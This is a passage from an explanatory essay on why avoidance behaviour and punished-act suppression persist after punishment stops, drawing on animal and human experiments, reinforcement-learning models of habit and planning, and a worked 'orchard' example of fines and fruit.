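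At this point nothing strengthens or weakens the jump. If the experimenters turn the shocks off, the next jump yields a reward of 0, as the critic predicted, so the preference for jumping does not change. Relief trains the response, as in two-factor theory, but here the actor stores the result separately, so the response can continue without fear. A dog could therefore keep jumping calmly for a very long time.

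A critic that learns slowly makes the preference stronger, because the buzzer seems bad for longer and each jump keeps bringing relief. In this example the errors add up to 1/α, where α is the critic's learning rate, so the total is 2 at a rate of 0.5, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.01.

The effort of jumping does not by itself gradually weaken the response. Suppose each jump carries a reward of −0.2 for the effort. The value of the buzzer then settles at −0.2 instead of 0, so the critic correctly predicts the effort and the error is zero again.

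The negative reward for jumping matters only when the dog doesn't jump. If it waits and nothing happens, the error is 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, which strengthens waiting. If jumping had a reward of 0, the error would be 0, and the dog would have no reason to change even after finding out that the danger was gone. But if the moments after the buzzer still have bad values, as in the chain, the first hesitation takes the dog from −0.2 to −1. That error of −0.8 discourages waiting before the dog can learn that waiting is safe.

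### Signals of safety

Successful avoidance can also earn something good. In a 2011 experiment by Beck and colleagues, a tone warned rats of shocks that would start after a minute, and pressing a lever ended the trial. A safe interval followed, which a flashing light marked for half of the rats. When the experimenters stopped the shocks, they also removed the light. Females that had trained with the light stopped pressing sooner than females that had trained without it, but the light had made no difference in males.

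*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* (2015) reproduces this pattern with an actor-critic model. In the simulation the light acquired a positive value, probably because the shocks had given the cage a negative one. Nothing bad happened while the light was on, so the values of the cage and the light together had to come to about zero, which meant the light's had to be positive. Pressing the lever therefore brought a small reward as well as preventing a shock. Taking the light away removed that reward, and pressing faded faster.

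Alternatively, the rat may take any change in the cage as a sign that the rules are different. If so, a light that first appeared after the shocks stopped should also have sped up extinction. It did not in the simulation, though nobody had tried this with rats.

The simulated females differed from the simulated males in two settings, a shock twice as bad and a critic that learned at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05. The loss of the light mattered because the critic learned slowly. The slow critic also led to somewhat more avoidance during training, as the sum of the errors above would suggest. The fit was imperfect, since the light helped simulated males learn avoidance faster but had no such reliable effect in real males. But on this account, a reassuring signal that follows a precaution can keep it going after the threat has gone, so anyone who wants the precaution to fade should look at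 what follows it.

### Free precautions and expensive ones

If the downsides of a precaution matter, as the actor-critic model implies, people should be slow to drop one that has none. Vervliet and Indekeu's experiment fits this. Twenty young adults watched a picture of an office in which a desk lamp turned blue before an electric shock to the arm and yellow when no shock was coming. During eight trials with each colour, they could cancel the shock by clicking a red button. The researchers then removed the button and the shocks and showed each colour another 8 or 12 times. Finally, they returned the button for four trials per colour, still without shocks.

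People clicked less than before, but they still clicked far more often at the blue lamp than at the yellow one. Their ratings of danger fell while they had the button, then jumped back to about the level they had reached before anyone could avoid a shock when the button disappeared. The ratings fell gradually over the shock-free trials and stayed low when the button returned. When the researchers removed it again, the ratings rose.

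So the clicking had hidden the fear without removing it, and people started clicking again after the fear had faded. In a second experiment, the researchers left the button in the picture but told people not to use it. This reduced later clicking more than removing the button had, but did not end it.

The clicking seems a sensible precaution, because a click had no downside, four trials are very few, and the button's return may have looked like a return to the phase with shocks. More anxious participants also tended to click at the yellow lamp, which had never signalled a shock, but this needless clicking decreased after the shock-free trials.

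*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024) reports three experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for food. When a tone sounded, they could avoid the shock at its end by stepping onto a platform, but they couldn't reach the lever from there. Each of these rats had a *yoked* partner, which received a shock whenever the first rat did and could do nothing to prevent it. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of having avoided shocks from the effect of the shocks themselves.

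The researchers expected that a history of control would help the avoiders learn that the tone had become safe, but it made little difference. Freezing, the usual sign of fear in rats, fell by a similar amount in both groups in the first two experiments. In the third, it fell significantly only in the avoiders. Where the platform stayed available, the rats used it significantly less after a single session without shocks, whereas Solomon's dogs kept avoiding long after the shocks stopped.

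López-Moraga and colleagues attribute the decline in avoidance to the food that rats gave up by staying on the platform. A hungry rat has a reason to step off during the tone, and by stepping off it learns that the floor is safe. The explanation is plausible, but none of the three experiments included a group that could avoid without giving up food, and the rats had only two days of avoidance training. In the third experiment, which had the shortest extinction phase, avoidance was not significantly lower at the end of extinction than at the end of training.

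Avoidance isn't guaranteed to stop when the animal has to give something up for it, either. Vervliet and Indekeu describe an earlier study by Bravo-Rivera and colleagues that used the same kind of platform. The experimenters stopped the shocks and kept the platform away until the rats no longer froze. When they put the platform back, the rats started using it again.

Some anxious patients take small precautions, such as carrying anxiety pills or rehearsing every sentence before a party. The usual advice is to stop these, because a patient who gets through the party may credit the rehearsal. But López-Moraga and colleagues cite work in which such precautions did not harm the outcome of therapy and made patients more willing to face what they feared. That willingness matters because, in one sample of 2,606 patients, about three in ten left exposure therapy before the eighth session.

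### From the dog's jump to the forbidden fruit

Mowrer thought that all of this also applies to a punished act, even when, as in the orchard, there is no barrier to jump or button to press. In his view, fear works the same way in punishment as in avoidance, except that the frightening signals come from the animal's own behaviour, such as the feel of the lever under its paw. Holding back then reduces the fear, just as jumping does.

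Solomon used this idea to suggest how to make the effects of punishment last. If a rat gets a very brief shock for pressing a lever, the shock ends before the rat can do anything about it, and only its fear of the lever has to fade before it presses again. But if the shock continues until the rat huddles in a corner, the rat also learns to huddle as a precaution. It then has to unlearn both the fear and the huddling. Solomon offered this as an untested prediction.

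He had better evidence that offering a rewarded alternative also makes suppression last. In 1943 Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for it. Once the animals had given up that route, the experimenters opened a second one, and the animals never took the first again. As in the hot-stove effect, they did not find out whether the old route was still dangerous, and here they had no need to, because the new route also led to food.

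### Removing the cause or forcing the encounter

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) trained policy-gradient agents in small grid worlds and altered their rewards to produce behaviour resembling seven psychological disorders, two of which involved avoidance. In the anxiety version, an agent chose between a valuable goal at the end of a corridor lined with lava and a goal worth 15 per cent as much on open ground. It was penalised whenever a threat was in view. At the highest penalty, no agent chose the valuable goal, whereas ordinary agents chose it 73 per cent of the time. In the trauma version, an agent received a shock on the short route to its goal and learned to take a long detour.

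Prasad then removed the penalty or the shock and continued training. The agents took the feared route only 20 per cent of the time on average in both versions, over five training runs for each. The margin of error was ±39 percentage points, which is what one complete recovery and four complete failures would produce. If that is what happened, most of the agents didn't recover at all in the time available, rather than all recovering slowly.

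Unlike the avoiders, agents whose behaviour depended on an extra reward abandoned it when the reward ended. Some had learned to keep returning to a checkpoint for a bonus, and others to sit on a "drug" tile. They were still doing what had been rewarded, so they soon learned that the reward had stopped, while the avoiders never tested whether the punishment had.

Rewarding agents for reaching the feared route failed for the same reason, because they never got there and so never received the reward. Penalizing the safe route worked, with Prasad reducing the penalty to zero during training. When tested afterwards in the original world, the anxious agents took the feared route 93 per cent of the time over 15 runs, and the traumatized agents took it 90 per cent of the time over 10 runs. The margins again fit an all-or-nothing result, with 14 of the 15 anxious agents and 9 of the 10 traumatized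 agents recovering.

Prasad calls this exposure with response prevention, but the procedure punishes the agent for taking the safe route rather than blocking that route. This is closer to what made some of Solomon's animals avoid more. The penalty probably works in the simulation because it changes the agent's estimate of only the safe route, whereas a shocked animal becomes more afraid of the whole situation. The 93 per cent result is well above the 73 per cent for agents that had never been anxious, so the extra training, or the penalty itself, may have done more than undo the avoidance.

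### Why avoidance should still fade

These mechanisms slow the disproof, but none makes ordinary avoidance permanent. Animals hesitate, get distracted and jump late, and each lapse without a shock raises the value the agent gives to a state it normally avoids. In the model of Moutoussis and colleagues, avoidance driven by low values must eventually fade for this reason, as it did in the rodents. They also argue more generally, from the rules of probability, that belief in the danger must fall whenever a lapse goes unpunished. The exceptions are a precaution that never lapses and one so easy to keep up that the agent gains nothing by dropping it.

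This makes it hard to explain anxiety disorders by avoidance alone. People with these disorders do not avoid perfectly, yet their avoidance often fails to fade and may even grow. Moutoussis and colleagues therefore suggest that some people learn the wrong lesson from a lapse in avoidance. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel that a six is close, though the next roll is no more likely to produce one. Similarly, a woman who fears ridicule in coffee shops might go to one with a friend, feel anxious, hear no unkind word, and conclude that she had a narrow escape.

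This proposal still needs testing. The researchers suggest adapting a slot-machine game so that people narrowly miss large losses instead of large wins, to see whether anxious players treat a near miss as a loss. If they do, response prevention alone would not be enough, because they could take each safe encounter as further evidence of danger.

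## When avoidance becomes a habit

A dog that keeps jumping when a buzzer sounds, long after the last shock and with no sign of fear, seems to be jumping out of habit. Psychologists use "habit" only for behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Habit could explain why avoidance outlasts punishment, but so could a mistaken belief that the punishment still applies. Two tests help distinguish these explanations.

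### Two tests for a habit

*Outcome devaluation* lowers the value of an outcome while the animal is away from the task. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might eat its fill of that food, or be made ill by an injection after eating it. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever but withholds the food, because a rat that tasted it again could learn from the taste to stop pressing. If the rat presses less than before, it is taking the food's new value into account, and its pressing is *goal-directed*. If it presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a *habit*.

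*Contingency degradation* breaks the link between an act and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. The experimenter might deliver the food whether or not the rat presses the lever. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version, in which pressing prevents the food from coming. A goal-directed rat should press less in both versions.

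Both tests can be adapted to punishment. In studies of people, for example, experimenters can devalue a shock by removing the electrodes that deliver it, as *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) explains. In the orchard, an insurer could devalue the fines by promising the agent, before its next visit, to pay all its future fines. A warden could degrade the contingency by charging the agent 2 on every visit, whatever it does. Taking a fruit would then be worth −1 and leaving it −2, so the agent would have no reason to hold back.

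After the fines stop, an agent that mistakenly still expects one, and wants to avoid it, will leave the fruit for a goal-directed reason. Stopping the fines is therefore not the same as either test.

Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, raise the same problem with experiments on anxiety. Avoidance that persists after extinction may be a habit, but it may also come from an exaggerated sense of threat, so they want researchers to measure fear alongside avoidance. They attribute the avoidance in Vervliet and Indekeu's blue-lamp experiment to threat, because the participants had only a few trials to practise clicking and still showed some fear. Avoidance that remains after response prevention has removed the fear is a better candidate for habit. Even then, the fear may have returned by itself, or the precaution may take so little effort that there is no reason to drop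 it.

### Cached values and who is in charge

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed the best-known computational account of habit, in which habits are choices made from cached values. On their account, the brain contains both a planner and a model-free learner, and *arbitration* gives control of behaviour to whichever is less uncertain about the values of the actions.

Early in training, the planner usually controls behaviour because it can combine a few experiences into a useful prediction. But its calculations contain errors that further practice does not remove, while the model-free learner's cached values become more accurate with each try. Given enough practice in a stable situation, the model-free learner takes over. This would explain why animals often pass the devaluation test after a little training and fail it after a lot.

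A cached value fails the devaluation test because the insurer's promise does not change it. It can pass the contingency test, though, because when the warden charges the agent for leaving the fruit, the agent gets new evidence about the act it is performing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of leaving falls below −1 on the seventh charged visit, and the agent takes the fruit.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, use a later version of arbitration that relies on prediction errors. The model keeps a running average Ω of the size of the model-free system's errors:

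Ω ← Ω + η(|error| − Ω)

In the model, the cached values count as more reliable when Ω is smaller. The planner's reliability is calculated in parallel, from how well it predicts what each act leads to. When the two systems are equally reliable, a fixed bias favours the model-free one.

In the orchard, an agent that leaves the fruit expects 0 and gets 0, so with η = 0.1, fifty such visits shrink Ω to about 0.5% of its starting value. The planner also makes no errors, because leaving always leads where it predicts. The two systems therefore tie, and the bias gives control to the cached value, even if that value is out of date.

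### Repetition without value

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig reject the link between habits and cached values. In their model, which they present in *Habits without values* (2019), an act becomes a habit because the agent keeps doing it, whether or not it turns out well. Each act a has a habit strength H in each situation s, and after every choice the strengths change by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H(x − H(s, a))

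Here x is 1 for the act the agent has just performed and 0 for every other act, and α_H is the rate at which habits form. The rule does not include reward.

This kind of habit can't start by itself. A system that learns values must first make the agent stop taking the fruit, and the habit system then copies that choice. Over a long period of fines, an agent that chooses at random 5 per cent of the time leaves the fruit on 97.5 per cent of visits, so its habit strength approaches 0.975 for leaving and 0.025 for taking. The copying continues after the fines stop, so a habit that was still forming keeps getting stronger even though the agent would no longer be fined for taking the fruit.

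Only a change in behaviour can undo a habit of avoidance. If α_H is 0.001 and something makes the agent take a fruit on every visit, the habit of taking becomes stronger than the habit of avoiding after about 670 fruits. Sweeter fruit would not speed this up. A cached value, however, depends on how good the fruit is. With α = 0.1, a single fruit worth 10 would raise the agent's estimate from −1 to +0.1, and the agent would choose fruit from then on.

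| | Insurer promises to pay the fines | Warden charges every visit | Agent eats seven unfined fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | takes the fruit | takes it after learning of the charge | takes the fruit |
| Cached value | leaves it | takes it after seven visits | takes the fruit |
| Value-free habit | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |

In this model, the agent chooses by a weighted combination of values and habit strengths. If it simply adds the two, leaving scores 0.975 and taking scores its cached value plus 0.025, so the cached value has to reach 0.95 instead of 0 before the agent prefers taking the fruit. That takes roughly 35 unfined fruits rather than seven, or about 1,400 visits rather than 280. If habit counts twice as much, the cached value would have to exceed 1.9, but a fruit is worth only 1, so the agent could keep leaving it almost indefinitely even with an accurate cached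 value.

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulated agent that does break its habit. One act brought a reward half the time and another never did, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The agent soon assigned a higher value to the newly rewarded act, but its habit changed much later, after it had been choosing that act consistently for some time. This agent could detect the change because its usual act stopped bringing rewards, a signal that the agent in the orchard doesn't get.

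Miller and colleagues separate habits from cached values for two main reasons. First, older theories of habit, such as William James's, emphasize repetition. Second, goal-directed and habitual behaviour depend on clearly different brain circuits, while signals related to planning and to cached values largely overlap, mostly in the goal-directed circuits. They therefore group cached values with planning, as two ways of pursuing value.

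It is less clear that leaving a fruit alone can become a habit of this sort. Repetition strengthens actions, such as jumping a barrier or walking past the tree. If the agent simply doesn't act, there may be nothing to strengthen. The experiments that follow all involve a response, so they bear more directly on active avoidance than on suppression.

### Two systems that add up

Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson proposed a dual-system theory specifically for avoidance. Its two systems each add strength to the response instead of competing to control it.

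The goal-directed system calculates the correlation, over recent stretches of time, between how often the animal responded and how often it was shocked. A strongly negative correlation means that responding prevents shocks. The habit system strengthens a response when something good comes right after it. In avoidance, this can be feedback from the response, such as a tone that the animal hears only when it is safe. After long training, the animal responds at such a steady rate that little variation is left to correlate, so the goal-directed system contributes less and habit drives most of the responding.

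When the shocks stop, every stretch of time has zero shocks, however often the animal responds. Because the number of shocks never varies, its correlation with responding is undefined rather than zero. Whether the goal-directed part of avoidance lasts depends on whether the animal keeps its last estimate of that correlation when it can't calculate a new one. The habit part should last as long as the feedback still signals safety. Removing the feedback should therefore weaken avoidance, as removing the flashing light did in Beck's female rats.

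### Spoiling the sound of safety

Until recently, the devaluation test was hard to apply to avoidance because researchers disagreed about what rewards the response, and an experimenter cannot easily make the absence of a shock less valuable. Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024) solved this by training rats whose avoidance responses produced a tone that signalled safety, which gave the experimenters a reward they could devalue (*Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*).

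A burst of noise lasting up to 15 seconds warned each rat of a shock. If the rat ran to the other side of the box in time, the noise stopped, no shock came, and a five-second tone sounded. The rats had one session of 30 trials a day, some for five days and others for 20. The experimenters removed rats that avoided fewer than 70 per cent of the shocks in the fifth session, so the results come from animals that were good at the task.

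Next, the researchers put the rats in a different box and turned the safety tone into a warning by pairing it with shock 40 times. A comparison group got equal numbers of tones and shocks, but never together. For the test, all the rats went back to the first box and heard the noise 15 times. Running no longer brought the tone or ended the noise, and there were no shocks.

Among males with five sessions of training, those that had learned to avoid with the tone as a signal before it was paired with shock ran much less than the others from the start of the test, and froze more. Another group had learned with a period of darkness as the signal before the researchers paired the tone with shock. These rats kept running, so the shocks had not simply made the animals too frightened to move. The rats trained with the tone had apparently been running to get it, and ran less because they no longer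 wanted it.

Males with 20 sessions of training ran just as much whether or not the tone had been spoiled, although they had clearly learned to fear it. This is the expected result if running had become a habit. By itself, however, it is weak evidence, because it comes from comparing eight rats with seven, and an effect could easily go unnoticed in groups that small.

Brain experiments strengthen the evidence that avoidance becomes a habit. Sears and colleagues modified neurons in rats' striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions, so that a drug could temporarily silence them. After five sessions, silencing the rear of the striatum's inner part reduced avoidance, while silencing its outer part had no effect. After 20 sessions, silencing the inner part no longer had an effect. Silencing the outer part now reduced avoidance, but only in the 13 rats for which the tone no longer signalled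 safety, and not in the 10 for which it still did.

Sears and colleagues explain this with two coexisting systems, one driven by habit and the other by the tone's value. When the drug shuts down the habit, a rat that still values the tone runs to get it, so its behaviour looks the same. A rat that no longer values the tone has lost both reasons to run. The drug's side effects can't account for the difference, since both groups received it. The result also suggests that the heavily trained rats still knew what the tone was now worth but had kept running out of habit.

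Pairing the tone with shock in a separate box did not change female rats' avoidance after either amount of training. Tests of their fear suggest that they had learned the tone was bad in that box but still good in the box where they had learned to avoid, which is a simpler explanation than females forming habits sooner. Heavily trained females froze for 53 per cent of the time that the tone sounded in the shock box, but only 5 per cent in the avoidance box. When the researchers tried to solve this by pairing the tone with shock in the avoidance box, the groups still did not differ.

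Contingency degradation worked better in females. This experiment had no warning noise, and a shock came every five seconds unless the rat ran across. Each run earned a tone and 30 seconds of safety. Some rats then also received tones, each with its own 30 seconds of safety, whatever they did. This cut avoidance by about half in males, and females also avoided significantly less, in experiments at two institutes. So after moderate training, both sexes seem to run in order to get safety. The researchers did not try this test after long training.

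In moderately trained male rats, the safety tone that followed each run behaved like a goal. These results fit less neatly with Perez and Dickinson's theory, in which safety feedback strengthens the habit while the goal-directed system deals with shocks. A rat that runs to get the tone can keep avoiding after the shocks stop without having formed a habit, if the tone still follows the run.

People will also work for a safety signal. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, participants responded more for a signal that had followed successful avoidance than for an unfamiliar one.

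### Planning around pain

Wang, Lee and colleagues looked for the two systems in 15 people who made pairs of choices to avoid electric shocks. Each pair led to a coloured coin worth 0, 1, 2 or 4 shocks. In some blocks, the number on the coin always applied. In others, each trial began with a named colour, and any coin of a different colour brought four shocks. Because the named colour kept changing, people had to keep working out which coin to aim for and how to get it.

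A model that combined planning with cached values described the choices well. People relied more on planning when the colour mattered and more on cached values when it did not. They also switched between the two more than people in an earlier study who played a similar game for money. That comparison is less certain because the people in the earlier study played inside a brain scanner.

In the blocks where colour did not matter, the best second choice was the right-hand option when choices led predictably to their usual results, and the left-hand option when the results were close to random. In the near-random blocks, people chose correctly less often than if they had guessed. This looks like a failure to adapt, and they may have been repeating the choice that worked in the predictable blocks. However, the blocks lasted only five to seven trials and nobody announced them, so people had little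 chance to notice the change. The shocks also never stopped during the experiment, so it is better evidence of how people divide control between the two systems than of what persists after punishment stops.

*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing persistence. Its 192 online participants chose between two actions, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials, a gold circle earned a point and a black one did nothing, while on others, a black circle lost a point and a gold one did nothing. The screen showed these values during each choice, so participants didn't need to remember them.

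Many people kept avoiding black circles on trials when the circles were harmless. They also sought gold circles when these were worthless, but the evidence for that was weaker. In simulations, a player who attended only to the circles that currently counted earned about 40 per cent more than one who always sought gold and avoided black.

Lack of exploration can't explain this, because after every choice people also saw what the other action would have produced. Nor were they repeating a fixed response, because the chances that each action would produce a black circle drifted throughout the game, and people kept track of them. They went on treating one of the results as bad even after the screen showed that it wasn't.

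Sharp and colleagues regard this as planning with a shortcut, since always avoiding black circles spares a person the effort of switching goals. This is a problem for the devaluation test, because people avoided the black circle even after it had lost its negative value. That would normally count as a sign of habit, but the behaviour was too flexible to be a response triggered by a situation. An agent in the orchard could likewise have learned that a fine notice no longer costs anything and still choose a route that avoids one.

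### Avoidance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

Avoidance habits interest clinicians because of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing their hands or checking locks. Ball and Gunaydin describe how compulsive checking might develop. A person first checks the lock to keep out burglars, then gets a moment's relief from each check, and eventually checks whenever they leave home, without any particular aim.

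Claire Gillan and colleagues tested this idea by training patients and healthy volunteers to avoid shocks, then disconnecting the electrodes for some of the shocks. Patients kept making the useless response more than volunteers did. Ball and Gunaydin stress that the groups did not differ in skin conductance, a measure of fear based on sweating, so greater fear is an unlikely explanation. They also stress that the difference appeared only after many avoidance trials, as would be expected of a habit. Brain imaging of patients has also linked persistent avoidance to the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum.

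Practice has a similar effect on rats. In a study the same review describes, extra avoidance training made rats more likely to keep avoiding after extinction with response prevention. That treatment makes a mistaken belief a less likely reason for their persistence.

However, the difference between patients and healthy people seems modest. Sears and colleagues call the patients' habits "slightly stronger", and other researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether people with OCD rely more on habit in general. Sharp and colleagues' results suggest that chronic worry may involve something else. In their exploratory analysis, people who worried more also avoided harmless black circles more, but people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms did not.

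*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (Badarnee, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that relief keeps strengthening avoidance in some disorders. Relief should fade as a person comes to expect safety, just as the prediction error fades in the actor-critic account of the calm dog. If it doesn't fade, each unnecessary precaution still brings relief, which strengthens the habit further. One study offers some support. People's ratings of relief usually declined as they learned to avoid, but not among those who tolerated distress poorly.

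### The trouble with making habits in the laboratory

Healthy people usually still pass the devaluation test after long training, although they should fail it too if repetition turns avoidance into a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, in tasks that included avoiding bad outcomes as well as earning good ones. One earlier study had succeeded with food rewards, but two larger studies could not replicate the result.

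*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found that long training did not make participants more likely overall to slip by responding for outcomes that had lost their value. Repetition did make responses feel more automatic to them, and those who felt this more strongly made more of these slips. Even in animals, the effect of overtraining does not always replicate.

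Defenders of the habit theory usually argue that laboratory training is too short. A few days of pressing keys may not compare with years of locking a front door, and a habit could take weeks or months to become measurable. This is plausible, but the theory will be hard to test until somebody runs training that long.

Some failures to detect habits may also be false negatives caused by the tests. Announcing that an outcome is now worthless prompts people to stop and think, which favours goal-directed control. Other studies indicate that habits show more clearly when people must respond within about 600 milliseconds, before a goal-directed choice can override them. Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation did not detect habits in people.

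But experimenters can also mistake a goal-directed act for a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this can happen when an experimenter only partly devalues an outcome, since people may keep responding because they still want it. The same could happen with avoidance, because somebody who suspects that the electrodes may still work has a good reason to press the button.

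In response to the failures, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested repetition directly in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. In ordinary training, people choose the best option most often, so repetition and reward increase together. The researchers designed one task that varied them separately and another without rewards, and trained people over several days under time pressure. Options that people had chosen more often in training influenced their behaviour more in the test, as the value-free account predicts.

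The same people also took the older devaluation and contingency tests and a task that measures reliance on cached values. Nebe and colleagues found no evidence that the study's different measures captured the same thing, and none of them was related to the habits that people reported in daily life. A person who counts as habitual on one test may not on another, so findings about "habit" from one kind of test do not necessarily apply to another.

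An avoidance habit may also weaken when people can pursue a reward. *Costly habitual avoidance is reduced by concurrent goal-directed approach* describes two experiments in which people practised responding to coloured screens to avoid an unpleasant outcome. After the researchers had devalued that outcome, they paid people for correct responses to pictures on the same coloured backgrounds. The paid response sometimes matched the old avoidance response and sometimes conflicted with it, in which case following the habit lost money. As the title indicates, pursuing the reward weakened the habit.

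## When a planner stops obeying

If somebody tells the planner in the orchard that the fines have ended, and it believes them, it removes the fine from its model, recalculates, and takes a fruit on its next visit. The claim that planners stop obeying at once is true in this case.

If nobody tells the planner, its model has to change first. How long that takes depends on what the planner assumes about fines.

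### A planner that thinks the odds are fixed

Suppose the planner assumes that every taking carries the same unknown probability q of a fine, now and for ever. Before it has any experience, it treats all values of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After f fines and u unfined takings, the rules of probability give it the estimate

q = (f + 1) / (f + u + 2)

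Taking a fruit is worth 1 − 2q, so it beats leaving only when q is below ½. After 100 takings, all fined, q is 101/102, or about 0.99. Another 100 takings without a fine would lower q to exactly ½ (101/202), and one more would lower it to 101/203, just below ½. So this planner needs 101 unfined takings before taking looks worthwhile, while the model-free learner needed seven. If both take a fruit on one visit in 40 by random exploration, the planner recovers after about 4,040 visits, compared with 280 for the model-free learner.

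The number of unfined fruits the planner needs has no upper limit. After 1,000 fines, it would need 1,001. But a single fine is enough to make it give up fruit, because that fine raises q from ½ to ⅔ and makes taking fruit worth −⅓. Nearly all of its 100 fines must therefore have come from exploration.

The planner does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumes that q never changes. If q were constant, a hundred fines should count as much as a hundred unfined fruits.

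The planner can drop that assumption by giving recent visits more weight. Suppose it moves its estimate of q a tenth of the way towards 1 after each fine and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each unfined fruit. Starting from q = 1, it values taking at 1 − 2(0.9)ⁿ after n unfined fruits. The cached value follows the same formula, so both cross zero at the seventh fruit. In the orchard, a planner that learns its model this way therefore has no advantage over a learner without a model.

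### A planner that expects enforcement to end

Now suppose the planner believes that enforcement has a 1 per cent chance of ending for good before each visit, and that the warden catches 99 per cent of takings while it lasts. If p is the probability that enforcement is still on, taking is worth

1 − 2 × 0.99 × p = 1 − 1.98p

which is positive once p falls below about 0.505.

A fine proves that enforcement is on, so at the next visit p is 0.99. Suppose the planner happens to take a fruit on that visit and no fine follows. Either the warden missed it (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099) or enforcement had ended (probability 0.01). The two are almost equally likely, so p drops to 0.0099/0.0199, or 0.497. By the following visit p is 0.493 and taking a fruit is worth +0.02, so the planner takes one, regardless of how many fines it received earlier.

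The same planner will also take fruit again without any new evidence. While it leaves the fruit alone, p shrinks by 1 per cent per visit, to 0.99ᵏ after k visits. Taking a fruit is worth −0.01 at the 67th visit after the last fine and +0.0003 at the 68th, so the planner takes one at the 68th. If the warden catches it, the count starts again.

From these numbers we can also work out how reliable an announcement that the fines are over must be to get the planner to take a fruit. On the visit after a fine, the planner puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of enforcement, so the announcement would have to be about 97 times as likely to reach it if true as if false. After 40 visits without a fine, twice as likely would be enough.

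However, even a planner that expects change may not return to the fruit. If it also thinks that a lapsed rule has a 2 per cent chance per visit of coming back into force, p settles at two thirds and taking the fruit is worth about −0.32, so the planner will never go back just by waiting.

### What one fruit is worth as a test

So far, the planner has valued a fruit only for itself. But taking a fruit without being fined also shows that later fruits are probably free of fines, and a planner that counts this *value of information* will accept a small expected loss to find out whether they are.

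For simplicity, we assume that the warden catches every taking and that the planner values distant visits as much as the next one. The planner loses 1 for each failed test and 1 for each visit on which it leaves a fruit it could have taken without being punished. A planner that tests every 68 visits loses about 38 more on average than an agent that knew at once when enforcement ended, almost all of it from missed fruit. The best interval is 14 visits, which reduces the loss to about 13, split evenly between failed tests and missed fruit.

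The planner that assumes the odds are fixed gets no such benefit. After 100 fines, it assigns a probability of only 1 in 2¹⁰¹ to q being below ½, so it has no reason to run the test, even if it is very patient.

| Agent | Unfined fruits needed | When it tries again |
|---|---|---|
| Cached value, learning rate 0.1 | 7 | only by random exploration |
| Planner, fixed odds, 100 fines | 101 | only by random exploration |
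| Planner, recent visits weighted at 0.1 | 7 | only by random exploration |
| Planner that expects an end | 1 | after 68 visits |
| The same, counting the value of information | 1 | after about 14 visits |

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which false beliefs about punishment can survive among people who test them rationally. Suppose elders teach children that lightning strikes criminals. Patient young people commit a few crimes to see what happens, find that lightning is no more frequent than before, and drop the belief. Very impatient people, who care only about the next payoff, may never test the belief, so they can keep it for life.

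Their other example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law discouraged false accusations because people wrongly believed that the river drowned the guilty more often than the innocent. An accuser could test this belief only by accusing an innocent person after a crime. Crimes were rare, so he would seldom have a chance to use what he learned. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in a class of simple games, such beliefs can persist even among patient learners.

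The orchard agent's belief is like the one about lightning, because taking fruit once would test it. But a warden might wrongly believe that letting a thief go would get them fired. As long as visitors leave the fruit alone, the warden rarely gets a chance to test this, so the fines could continue after the reason for them is gone.

### Watching others go unpunished

A planner can also learn by watching other people take the risk. The woman who feared ridicule in coffee shops, whom Moutoussis and colleagues call Susie, believed that everyone there was very well dressed. As an experiment agreed in therapy, she stood out of sight near a coffee shop for an hour and wrote down what people wore. Most of them were casually dressed and came to no harm. She said this gave her enough courage to start going in.

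In reinforcement learning terms, Susie lowered her estimate of the probability that casual clothes lead to ridicule before she entered, and this raised the value of entering. A learner that updates a cached value only from its own rewards could have learned nothing, however long it stood there.

How much a planner learns from seeing a stranger go unpunished depends on whether the same rules apply to both of them. Suppose the planner that expects enforcement to end puts the chance that it is still in force at 80 per cent, then sees a stranger take a fruit without being fined. If it assumes that the warden treats everyone alike, its estimate falls to about 4 per cent. If it thinks that half of all visitors may hold a permit, its estimate falls only to 67 per cent, and it keeps leaving the fruit until it sees a second stranger take one without being fined.

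### Programs with out-of-date models

Experiments with artificial agents show the same dependence on evidence. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) compares three agents in a maze after a gate on their route has closed. The Frozen agent kept its old map, headed for the closed gate and failed. The Oracle agent had the new information and abandoned the route almost immediately. The Local agent could correct its map only from what it could see, so it recovered once the closed gate came into view. It recovered sooner when it could see farther.

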